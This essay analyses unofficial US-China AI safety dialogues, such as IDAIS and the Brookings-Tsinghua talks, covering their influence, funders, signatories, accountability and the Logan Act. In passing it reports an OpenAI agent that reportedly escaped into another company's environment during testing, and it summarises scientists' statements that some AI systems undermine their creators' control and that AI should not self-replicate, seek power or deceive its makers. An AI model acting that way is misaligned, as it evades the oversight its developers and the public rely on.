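The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary, published in August 2024, is the most concrete thing the unofficial talks have produced for officials to use. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, encountered the problem it addresses in the talks that led to the meeting in Thailand. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. An American might write "system" where a Chinese expert wrote "platform". Dong Ting valued the glossary work because it showed where the two countries see risks differently, even when they use the same word.

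Even if experts find the glossary useful, governments may not have adopted it. Founders Pledge, which has put $100,000 into the Brookings dialogue, wrote only that the shared understanding of terms such as "autonomy" may influence the official talks. The passage on AI in the White House readout of November 2024 does not mention the glossary, and neither does the announcement of the new official dialogue in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Officials could still be using it. If they are, its influence would be subtle, since a negotiator who starts from someone else's definitions accepts some of that person's judgment about what the problem is.

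Besides vocabulary, the group that met in Thailand had been working on guidelines for testing military AI, which the Americans hoped to finalize there. In one exercise, a fictional country's weapon killed another country's pilot because its algorithm failed, and the players soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. The group therefore worked on rules for investigating such incidents, so that each country could trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. Agreeing on numbers was difficult. In one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 percent, perhaps as a joke, and the Americans were appalled.

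This work only loosely resembles the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The experts were writing rules for investigating accidents with weapons, while the governments announced a means of contact. The governments also had a more immediate prompt. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cited a growing number of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems, including an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into another company's environment during testing. Officials who read about such incidents would not need the experts to suggest a hotline.

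### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The strongest claims for the unofficial talks concern one sentence, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima in November 2024, on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Kahl linked it to the Brookings dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further at the Brookings webinar and said the presidents' progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Six months before Lima, Shanahan had argued that unofficial talks on AI in nuclear command should inform official ones. He was defending his own work, but he could not have been taking credit for the Lima statement, which did not yet exist. *Jack Shanahan* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow, records that he has continued to speak publicly about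 the talks.

The dates partly support these claims. Before the glossary came out, Brookings reported that the two teams shared an understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents' sentence came months later and closely resembles that understanding. Forrest's version is less convincing because the glossary was meant to define terms, and the presidents' sentence does not define "control".

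Washington, however, did not need experts to suggest the idea. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) noted that a Biden national security memorandum the month before had already forbidden using AI to get around existing launch protocols. It also described months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* cited earlier reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China towards such an agreement, and observed that the Chinese readout did not mention the agreement until the last sentence of its main text.

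The White House readout, in the archive of the American Presidency Project, presents the sentence as building on the official AI dialogue and the leaders' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. That passage does not mention unofficial talks. However, "candid and constructive" was a generous description of the official dialogue, given what Hass said about Geneva, and a government has reasons to credit its own meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made the statement before. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that it may sound like an easy diplomatic win.

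If the talks had an effect, it was probably in Beijing, whose position had to change. Chinese experts had accepted the principle in private well before their president did in public. But experts who work under Party direction would have been unlikely to accept a principle that the Party had ruled out, so their agreement may have reflected Beijing's openness to persuasion rather than caused it. Beijing's months of resistance also show that agreement among experts was not enough. The talks may have given American officials some confidence that Beijing would accept these words if pressed for long enough. That would have been useful, as information that helped a government pursue a policy it already held. A Chinese official could settle whether the talks influenced Beijing, but the people who have claimed credit for the talks are American participants and an Australian donor.

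### Public statements

There is no documented link between the statements of the IDAIS scientists and the official talks of 2024 or 2026. In 2024, the scientists met in Beijing and officials met in Geneva. Officials now share some of the scientists' concerns, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, but many other people had raised them too. Xiao Qian listed several sources of official interest in AI safety in 2026, including the heads of AI laboratories in the US and China and a US executive order in June.

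Xiao made only a modest claim for the scientists' influence, though she was well placed to make a larger one. Her center at Tsinghua helps run the Brookings dialogue, and she was writing three weeks before the two governments announced their own. She said that IDAIS and a growing number of track two dialogues were already discussing, at a technical level, many of the issues that officials could take up, and that the main obstacles were political. She added that Beijing had not published its own agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Beijing would probably have said more if Chinese signatories had been steering its position through public statements.

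Founders Pledge thinks joint statements may put more pressure on governments than private briefings do, partly because they reassure each country that it is not falling into a trap set by the other. This is possible, and a statement can change opinion without leaving a trace in any official document. Joint statements also raise the least concern about accountability of any route, because their text and signatories are public.

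### What would have happened anyway

It is hard to know what any of these dialogues changed, because no one can observe what the two governments would have done without them. Researchers usually compare many disputes instead. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Bohmelt, 2010) compared mediation by official actors, by unofficial actors, and by both together. Official mediation tended to work better than unofficial mediation, and combining the two could work better than either alone. Founders Pledge puts the combination at about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone.

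That factor means that if official mediators alone succeeded in 45 of 100 disputes, official and unofficial mediators together would succeed in 54. But the same gap can appear when the unofficial mediators contribute nothing. Suppose official mediators settle 60 percent of easy disputes and 30 percent of hard ones, with or without unofficial help. If they work alone on 50 easy and 50 hard disputes, they settle 30 and 15, or 45 in total. If unofficial groups prefer to join disputes that look easier to settle, 100 disputes with both kinds of mediator might consist of 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones. The officials would then settle 48 and 6, or 54 in total.

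This is a selection effect, and Founders Pledge gives reasons to expect one. Organizers may look for disputes where they can show success, and governments that badly want a settlement may invite every kind of help. Bohmelt partly addressed the problem with a statistical method that accounts for differences between conflicts that attract mediation and those that do not. The method does not address why some mediated conflicts also attract an unofficial mediator. Founders Pledge, which would benefit from a convincing number, calls the evidence weak and advises against relying on it. The study also concerns outsiders who mediate between parties to a conflict, while the AI talks involve only experts from the two rival countries, so even a sound estimate would be a poor guide to them.

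People who take part in the talks are often more cautious about them than their funders are. Scott Kennedy told NPR in September 2026 that the talks need some support from both governments. R. David Edelman, of the Brookings dialogue, does not think track two can ever claim more access than official diplomacy, and hopes only that it contributes better ideas. Xiao Qian told the 2025 webinar that political tension had limited her group's progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told the state-run newspaper China Daily in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters a great deal because it comes with approval from the top in China.

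If they are right, the talks have the most influence on governments that already want to listen, and that influence depends heavily on personal acquaintance. The participant who credited track two with the 2023 agenda described former officials who "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues. An expert with the same idea but no old colleagues in government would find it much harder to reach officials. Founders Pledge accordingly advises donors to look for organizers who can attract well-connected people and connect them with decision-makers.

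## Who takes part, who pays and to whom they answer

If these dialogues influence policy through personal relationships, whoever chooses the guests has some power over policy. IDAIS is the easiest dialogue to examine, because its participants sign what they agree on and its organizers publish the names. These lists are limited evidence, since they leave out anyone who refused an invitation, never received one, or attended without signing.

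### Founders and organizers

The four founders are eminent enough for ministers to read their letters. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu before he joined Tsinghua. They first met under the IDAIS name at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

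The Safe AI Forum, a small American non-profit, does most of the organizing. It began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in 2025. FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* that its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the new organization's board in a personal capacity. The forum's director, Fynn Heide, is a policy researcher. He studied philosophy, politics and economics and then worked on Chinese technology policy at several institutes, according to *Fynn Heide*, his profile on FAR.AI's website. In March 2026, the month before the London meeting, he took a delegation to Tsinghua University's College of Artificial Intelligence, where Yao is dean, the university reported.

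Each meeting also has local partners. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank endowed by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, worked with the forum on the 2024 Venice meeting. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is also dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting, and its director, Robert Trager, had signed the three previous statements. So a fairly small circle convenes and hosts the meetings, chooses the guests and signs the statements. Academic workshops often run this way, but few address their conclusions to states.

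Two of the five meetings took place in China and none in the United States. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organizers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". The organizers report no such session with serving American officials, though the scientists may well have briefed some elsewhere.

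### What the five statements ask for

The organizers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has the first four statements and their signatories. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, gives the full text of the fifth in Chinese and English.

| Meeting | Signatories listed | Main requests to governments |
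|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Register the most capable models, fund safety research, agree on red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Prohibit AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Set up international bodies for AI emergencies, require safety guarantees from developers, fund research on verification |
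| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Make safety testing and monitoring compulsory, agree on red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders and other researchers | Test models before release and delay some releases by law, screen orders for synthetic DNA, protect critical infrastructure |

The signatories have made specific requests from the start. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that their joint statement at Oxford contained technical and policy recommendations, and that Zhang called on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research. In Venice, they proposed an international body that would in time set standards and commit to ways of enforcing them. The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Legislatures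 usually insist on a say in trade sanctions of this kind.

The Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025 alongside China's annual World AI Conference, was about deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote, citing case studies, that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted developers of advanced models to carry out rigorous evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and to monitor models before and after release. They proposed an international body to coordinate standards for the red lines and check compliance, and asked for research into systems that are safe from the start, so that engineers need not add safeguards later.

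The London signatories met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026 and wrote more urgently. They expected that within a year non-state actors with very little capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities, and thought some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that crossed one would undergo testing, and its developer might have to delay its release. The signatories wanted this "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They emphasized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall one after release.

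They also asked developers to verify the identity of users of the most dangerous models, and to give trusted defenders early access to new models so that the defenders could repair software before attackers got the same tools. On biology, they proposed tiered oversight similar to the safety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Public authorities would test high-risk models early "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". They also proposed that governments compel companies that make custom DNA to check for dangerous sequences.

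This is an agenda for legislation, and much of it is sensible. But the worry about leaving judgments to developers alone also applies to scientists. The London signatories are asking elected governments to make decisions that companies now make by default, which would increase public control. They are also proposing what those governments should decide, including the kind of legal instrument, and they arrived at these proposals after three days of discussion among people the organizers invited.

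### In what capacity the signatories sign

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four statements, and six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Gleave, Heide and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Of the 32 who signed in Shanghai, 15 are based in China, and at least a dozen work on policy or governance rather than AI science. The 32 included Heide, two of his staff and Gleave, who sits on the forum's board. In Venice, Gleave and the forum's staff were five of the 31 signatories. Organizers who help write a text can reasonably sign it, but readers who see "scientists" in the headline may not expect their names.

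Several signatories held public posts. According to the titles on the organizers' page, Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's government agency for the digital economy. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, directed Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Karine Perset of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, signed at Oxford. Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at a research academy under China's industry ministry. Their participation brings IDAIS closer to track 1.5 than its reputation as a scientists' forum suggests.

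Other signatories worked for companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Chinese developers Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun have each had a senior person on at least one list. Nobody on the first four lists gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer, although rules on testing and release would apply to those firms as much as to any other.

The organizers print titles beside most names and keep them fairly current. Hadfield, for example, appears under the Beijing statement as a Johns Hopkins professor, while the account of the meeting places her at the University of Toronto. Bengio is listed as chair of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. He has some authorization in that role, because about thirty governments nominated the members of the report's advisory panel, but it does not extend to IDAIS. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister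 who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, appears with no title.

### Who "we" are

When signatories use "we" to mean more than themselves, they make a representative claim. In Saward's terms, they are both the makers and the subject of the claim, and states are its audience. The object, the group they claim to stand for, changes within a single document.

The meaning of "we" shifts within the London text. In "We assess" and "We recommend", it can only mean the people who signed. A few lines later, in a call for coordination "if we are to prevent societal-scale harm", it means everybody. Near the end, "We have warned of exactly this dynamic" refers to the signatories and their predecessors, but "we will need immediate action" again refers to everybody. The oddest case is in the organizers' summary of the Shanghai statement, which recommends "that we require safety assurance from developers",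 although only a government can require this.

Most authors shift between these meanings without noticing, but the shift gives one kind of sentence authority that belongs to another. The signatories know more than almost anyone about whether a model can find flaws in an operating system, so "we assess" deserves a good deal of deference. Suppose they also know that defenders need six weeks to fix the flaws that a new model could exploit. Whether a six-week delay is worth the harm to hospitals and small firms that would have used the model depends on whose losses matter more, and on that question a Turing Award winner's opinion counts no more than any other citizen's.

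If the signatories speak as citizens, they speak to different states. Bengio can ask Canada's government for a law as one of the people it answers to, but he has no such standing with China's. The remaining group they might all speak for is humanity, and some of the statements lean that way. As Silicon UK reported, the Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scholars introduced their manifesto against nuclear war by saying they spoke "as human beings". Anyone can do that, but nobody has a mandate to speak for humanity, and the IDAIS texts mostly keep to the more modest claim.

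The organizers publicize them less carefully, with headlines announcing that "international scientists" or "global AI scientists" have called for action. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization whose founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai text, called it the "Shanghai Consensus" in its *Special Edition*. The consensus was among 32 people who had accepted an invitation. A minister could easily mistake it for the consensus of a scientific field, and researchers who disagree have no procedure for correcting him other than writing their own statement.

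### Who pays

Few donors fund these talks, and the sums are small by the standards of foreign policy. Founders Pledge, which counts itself among the largest funders, estimates that backchannel programs involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year in philanthropic funding. A single $100,000 grant would therefore be 2.5 to 10 percent of a year's total.

The most recent published support for IDAIS is a 2026 grant from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a large Californian charity. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the grant under "Democracy, Rights, and Governance". The Safe AI Forum's earlier donors have closer ties to the movement to prevent AI catastrophe. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, reports two grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, its grant-making partner.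 The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Safe AI Forum does not appear among Tallinn's grants for 2025 or in the list the fund has published so far for 2026.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have both supported the Brookings dialogue. Founders Pledge has supported it too, along with several other channels.

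| Recipient | Donor | Published sum |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants |
| Safe AI Forum | Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 (2024) |
| Safe AI Forum, for IDAIS | Packard Foundation | $300,000 (2025), $150,000 (2026) |
| Brookings, US-China AI dialogue | Founders Pledge | $100,000 |
| Carnegie China, US-China dialogue | Founders Pledge | $100,000 |
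| INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, session on AI and biology | Founders Pledge | €115,000 |
| CNAS, Northeast Asia dialogue on AI governance | Founders Pledge | $250,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment, AI safety work including track two dialogues | Founders Pledge and other donors | $300,000 |

Founders Pledge made some of these grants itself and advised its members on others. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) gives the CNAS figure, and a separate Founders Pledge page describes the $300,000 for the Carnegie Endowment. Tallinn's 2025 round also recommended $311,000 for the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London meeting, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The grant was for general support, and it is unclear how much of it went to the meeting.

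The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS page on FAR.AI's website. This safeguard is useful, but it doesn't cover donors' own investments. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first large funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz as a participant. A rule that specifically delays open-weight releases could suit companies that keep their models' weights private, as Anthropic does. A good argument against doubting the London text on this ground is that its Chinese signatories accepted the recommendation against the interest of their own industry, whose leading laboratories often publish their weights. The signatories' stated reason, that nobody can recall a published model, also holds regardless of the donors' investments.

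### What donors can shape

Nothing published suggests that a donor has edited a statement, but donors can influence a dialogue more easily by choosing its subject. Founders Pledge, for example, paid €115,000 for one session on the overlap between AI and biology. The Chinese partner would probably have declined the same sum for a session on AI and political surveillance, but no funder of these channels seems to have made such an offer.

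Donors can pay for influence directly. One of the 2025 grants that Founders Pledge lists went to Brookings and the Hoover Institution for "enhancing the impact of Track II outcomes". Donors can also pay for good hotels, business-class flights and subsidized drinks, which Founders Pledge's analyst argues may be worth the money because senior people expect them and speak more frankly when they are provided. The Beijing meeting of IDAIS took place at the Aman Summer Palace, a luxury hotel. The analyst's reasoning may be sound, but this spending also makes the talks too expensive for groups without a wealthy backer.

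Sometimes one donor has several roles. The Berggruen Institute helped pay for the Brookings dialogue and worked with the Safe AI Forum on the Venice meeting. Its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the Venice statement, and its magazine, Noema, published the text. None of these roles was hidden. Donor involvement was a more serious problem for the Pugwash conferences of scientists during the Cold War, when their first patron, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, began to express his own political opinions.

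The relation between organizer and donor meets Bovens's conditions for accountability rather well, since a donor can question the organizer and stop paying. Packard's grants to IDAIS run for twelve months, so the Safe AI Forum has to persuade Packard again each year. The organizers therefore answer to a few foundations, contrary to the complaint that they answer to nobody, and those foundations answer to their boards or to a single rich man.

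Outsiders can see only part of that relationship in Tallinn's grants. In 2024, a panel of twelve recommenders estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and software combined the estimates into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust. Of the $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, $545,000 came from the recommendations of the main group of six. Separate groups that judged applications for their bearing on fairness and on freedom recommended nothing for the Forum. The fund has published the sums, but only three of the six members of the main group agreed to be named publicly.

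The field is also small enough that people judge their colleagues' funding applications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who signed the Shanghai statement, was one of Tallinn's recommenders in 2025, when the Oxford initiative that Trager directs applied. His group recommended nothing for the initiative, and its money came through the other groups. That counts against any suggestion of favoritism, but the public has no one to complain to if a future panel behaves worse.

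### Who is missing

Nobody on the first four IDAIS lists is identified as a member of a legislature. The closest is Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who signed in Venice. Lawmakers would have to pass most of what the signatories recommend, and they would bring some knowledge of what voters will accept. They might also have good reasons to stay away, since election opponents would be likely to run advertisements attacking a member of Congress who signed a text with Chinese officials' approval.

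Experts who doubt extreme risk are missing too. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio have signed IDAIS statements. LeCun, who has often dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, has signed none, though he may never have wanted to. The organizers can fairly reply that a workshop on preventing catastrophes needs people who believe catastrophes are possible. But AI researchers disagree about loss of control, and a statement presented as a consensus ought to give some sign of that.

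Choosing guests this way can mislead governments as well as the public. Suppose that three in ten leading AI researchers in each country fear that AI could escape human control, but nearly everyone in each delegation does. Each delegation then meets counterparts who nearly all share its fear, and reports at home that the other country's scientists are alarmed. Even though the delegates describe everyone they met accurately, both governments may overestimate their rival's willingness to accept limits.

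Party balance is harder to establish because the lists of signatories don't give party affiliations. Ed Felten (who signed at Oxford), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (Venice) and Dan Baer (Venice and Shanghai) all served in the Obama administration. No comparable figure from a Republican administration stands out. Former officials are useful in these talks partly because they have old colleagues in government, so a group drawn from one party loses much of its access when the other wins. A conservative voter would also have some reason to see a statement from such a group as the work of political opponents, whatever its merits.

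Most of the world is also absent. No signatory on the first four lists gives an institution in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan. The London signatories asked governments to pay particular attention to "regions where gaps in biosecurity capacity create shared vulnerabilities", but almost no one from those regions has been at the talks. Under Grant and Keohane's participation model, people who would suffer from an engineered pandemic should have some say in how to prevent one. The organizers have a practical case for starting with the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems, but that case rests on power and gives the absent countries no reason to feel represented.

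### The Chinese participants

Chinese participants need the Party's permission to attend, and the organizers on both sides expect them to report back. According to Founders Pledge's interviews, at official sessions they often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, but they may speak more candidly in side conversations. They are therefore accountable to the Party, which can punish them by refusing permission for the next trip or in much harsher ways.

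Most of their Western counterparts have no such authority above them, though the Singaporean officials are exceptions. A professor at a public university answers to her department for her teaching and research, and Bowman answers to Anthropic, but neither has to explain to a public body what they said in Shanghai. Americans who consult officials before a dialogue and brief them afterwards do so by custom.

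This imbalance affects what a signature on an agreement shows about each government's position. When a Chinese participant signs, one can fairly infer that Beijing has no strong objection, because signing would otherwise have been unwise, but an American's signature supports no inference about Washington. Each delegation may also assume that the other works as it does. Chinese officials who are used to professors speaking with permission may take an American's enthusiasm for a signal from the White House, and feel deceived when the White House does the opposite. An American may mistake an officially cleared position for a Chinese colleague's private conviction, and tell Congress that Chinese scientists independently share her view.

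One-sided authority also gives the Chinese state more control over what the talks reveal. It can decide which scientists travel and what they may discuss, while the US government can do little more than advise American delegates. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the 2025 meeting, is state-backed. The Chinese government therefore helped to host an event where Western scientists drafted recommendations to all governments and then presented them to Chinese officials.

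### Espionage and influence

Founders Pledge says it does not want its dialogues to be used for spying or for passing on non-public information, though it accepts that reassurance may travel through intelligence channels. The published statements contain no secrets, but the conversations carry a risk because knowledge that makes AI safer is hard to separate from knowledge that makes it more capable.

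Founders Pledge gives the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can make it better behaved but also makes it more useful, including to an army. Cyber evaluations raise a similar difficulty, because a researcher who explains how to test whether a model can break into a power grid also explains part of how to build one that can. The risk is probably modest at IDAIS, because much of what academic scientists know is already published. It grows with the share of participants from company laboratories, where the most valuable methods are unpublished.

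Influence is harder to guard against, because it works through honest people. Founders Pledge cites a Reuters report that Chinese delegates to an American-funded nuclear dialogue gave assurances that China would not resort to atomic threats over Taiwan. The delegates may have been telling the truth or saying what Beijing wanted Washington to believe, and may not have known which. Founders Pledge advises organizers to question participants soon after each session and to compare claims across dialogues and against independent evidence such as satellite images. This works for missile silos but less well for software, where there may be nothing to photograph. Agreement among Chinese delegations to several dialogues also proves very little if the same authority briefs them all.

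The talks can also carry Western influence into China. Founders Pledge's report presents track two as a way for philanthropists to affect policy discussions in closed societies where they cannot give money directly. A Chinese official could fairly describe that as foreign foundations paying to change Chinese policy. An American who would be alarmed by a Chinese foundation doing the same in Washington should at least understand the objection. The best answer to it is that the IDAIS recommendations are public and address all governments equally, so nobody is trying to get China to accept something in secret that Western states would refuse.

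### Why the access matters

Defenders of the talks reply that the participants' closeness to the Chinese state is the main reason to hold them. They argue that a dialogue with Chinese experts who had no connection to the Party would be freer but would change nothing in Beijing. Founders Pledge even argues that effective track two dialogues may need to be track 1.5 in practice, with briefings and connections that reach decision-makers. On this view, it helps that scientists must report back, because they carry the message to officials.

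Some evidence supports the reply. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in forming policies and regulations. The claim should be discounted somewhat, because he is a founder speaking in the organizers' own publicity and he named no regulation. But inventing a foreign influence on Chinese policy would be risky for him. Concordia AI also reported that after the Shanghai meeting Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, which few foreign scientists could arrange by writing to a ministry.

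The best outside account of how Chinese scientists affect their government is a Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The study traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. The "policy entrepreneurs" who built it, as the study calls them, spent years positioning themselves, taking part in international discussions of advanced AI while working within China's own priorities for developing the technology. AI safety became more legitimate as a possible concern of Chinese policy when leading Chinese scientists appeared at the 2023 British summit and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

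If Carnegie is right, the Chinese participants do more than relay their government's views. The Party decides what they may do, but within those limits they brought their government an idea it had not given them, and foreign recognition made that easier. An American who signs a statement with such a scientist may be strengthening the scientist's position in China. This benefit would disappear if Western scientists refused to meet anyone who needed permission to travel.

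The study supports the unofficial talks only indirectly. Chinese scientists gained legitimacy from several kinds of foreign recognition, including the British summit, which was an official event, and the extinction statement, an open letter that people could sign without meeting anyone. Carnegie also has an interest in the subject, since it convenes its own US-China dialogues and its president, Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. The study is still more persuasive than most claims for the talks because it attributes much of the change to Chinese people pursuing Chinese aims.

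None of this means the Chinese public has consented. Chinese citizens did not choose their delegates, cannot remove the officials who did, and have little freedom to object in print to a statement made in their name. Western voters don't choose their side's participants either, but they can at least vote against a government that adopts the recommendations.

The difference matters most where a recommendation gives the state more power over individuals. The London signatories want developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models, monitor misuse, and cooperate with the police, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". In Britain, a user who thought the safeguards inadequate could go to court or to a newspaper. In China, the state that would enforce the checks also controls the courts and the press, and it could cite a text signed by some of the world's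 most admired scientists as a reason to watch its citizens more closely. The recommendation therefore poses a greater risk to users in China, who have had the least chance to comment on it.

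## The Logan Act and the law on private diplomacy

The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for US citizens to deal without authorization with a foreign government over a dispute with the United States. It applies to Americans who take part in these talks but not to their Canadian or British colleagues. No court has convicted anyone under the act, but politicians often bring it up when a private citizen seems to be conducting diplomacy. It is the closest US law comes to requiring authorization for unofficial talks.

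### A doctor in Paris

In 1798 the United States and France were close to war. French ships were seizing American merchant vessels, and the French foreign minister, Talleyrand, had rebuffed President John Adams's envoys. George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor and Quaker who belonged to the opposition party, decided to try to make peace on his own. *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how he sailed on 12 June with a certificate of citizenship from his friend Thomas Jefferson, who was both vice president and leader of the opposition. Talleyrand received Logan, newspapers hailed him as an envoy of peace, and the French government lifted its embargo and freed captured American sailors.

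Logan's visit may have had no effect on French policy. *Silent No More* (Tedford 2010), a defense of the Act, notes the general view that France had already intended to make these concessions and found his visit a convenient occasion for them. It is similarly hard to know how much credit the AI talks deserve for what governments do afterward.

Adams suspected that Logan had gone to France to help his party in the next election. Logan replied that he had only wanted to prevent a war and had claimed no public authority. *The Logan Act*, an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave the attorney general on 18 December 2020, quotes the debate in Congress at length. Representative Roger Griswold, who proposed the law, argued that the Constitution had given negotiation to the president. If private citizens could take over that power, he said, the people might as well meet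 and legislate for Congress.

Representative Nathaniel Smith's worry was closer to the modern concern that private talks can shape the government's agenda. He admitted that the government need not adopt a treaty that a private person had drafted, but said officials would be "obliged to sit down and form an opinion on" it. President Adams signed the Logan Act on 30 January 1799.

### The text and the two indictments

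The Logan Act applies to any US citizen, "wherever he may be", who communicates directly or indirectly with a foreign government, or with its officers or agents, "without authority of the United States". The citizen must intend either to influence how that government acts in "disputes or controversies" with Washington, or to "defeat" US "measures". The penalty is a fine, up to three years in prison, or both. Citizens may still ask a foreign government to redress an injury they suffered from it or its subjects.

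Grand juries have issued two indictments under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018). The first was in 1803, against Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article supporting a separate western nation allied to France. He apparently fled the state, and the United States bought the Louisiana Territory later that year, which made his proposal largely moot.

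The second defendant, Jonas Levy, held a Mexican grant to build a road across the Isthmus of Tehuantepec. He wrote to Mexico's president urging him to reject a treaty with Washington that favored a rival American company. The Congressional Research Service dates the indictment to 1853, but the Justice Department's date of 1852 is correct, since newspapers reported Levy's arrest in February 1852 and one reprinted the indictment. Prosecutors dropped the case when the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter. Prosecutors today would have similar trouble proving what an American said to Chinese officials in private, although a court could order other Americans who were in the room to testify.

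### Authority, and what a briefing changes

No court has fully interpreted the Act, so its limits have to be inferred from its wording, its history and the opinions of lawyers. The most useful guide is *The Logan Act and its Limits* (2017), in which the law professors Hemel and Posner argue that courts can and should read the Act narrowly. The Justice Department's opinion is broader in places, and it matters because the department decides whether to prosecute.

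Both agree that a person can have "authority of the United States" without holding office. Presidents have used private emissaries since George Washington's time, and the executive branch can also permit a citizen to go. The original Act exempted anyone with the government's "permission or authority". Congress dropped the word "permission" in 1948, but the department thinks Congress did not intend to change the Act's meaning.

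Very little government permission may be enough to satisfy the Logan Act. In 1961 Eleanor Roosevelt, the union leader Walter Reuther and others tried to trade tractors for the prisoners Cuba had taken in the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. When critics accused them of breaking the Act, Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department wrote that the negotiations "might be of doubtful legality" except that President Kennedy had indicated he did not object. In 1975 the State Department defended two senators, George McGovern and John Sparkman, who had met Cuban officials. It wrote that the executive branch had not encouraged the trip but had known what they planned to do in Cuba and had approved their passports for it. Hemel and Posner conclude that a government authorizes a contact if it knows what the citizen intends to do and does not object.

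These are weak precedents, because executive officials wrote both opinions and each also rested on other grounds. The Justice Department saw no dispute between the two governments over the prisoners, and McGovern had told the Cubans that he came "to listen and learn". Even so, a prosecutor would find it awkward to charge someone who had relied on the government's own view of the law.

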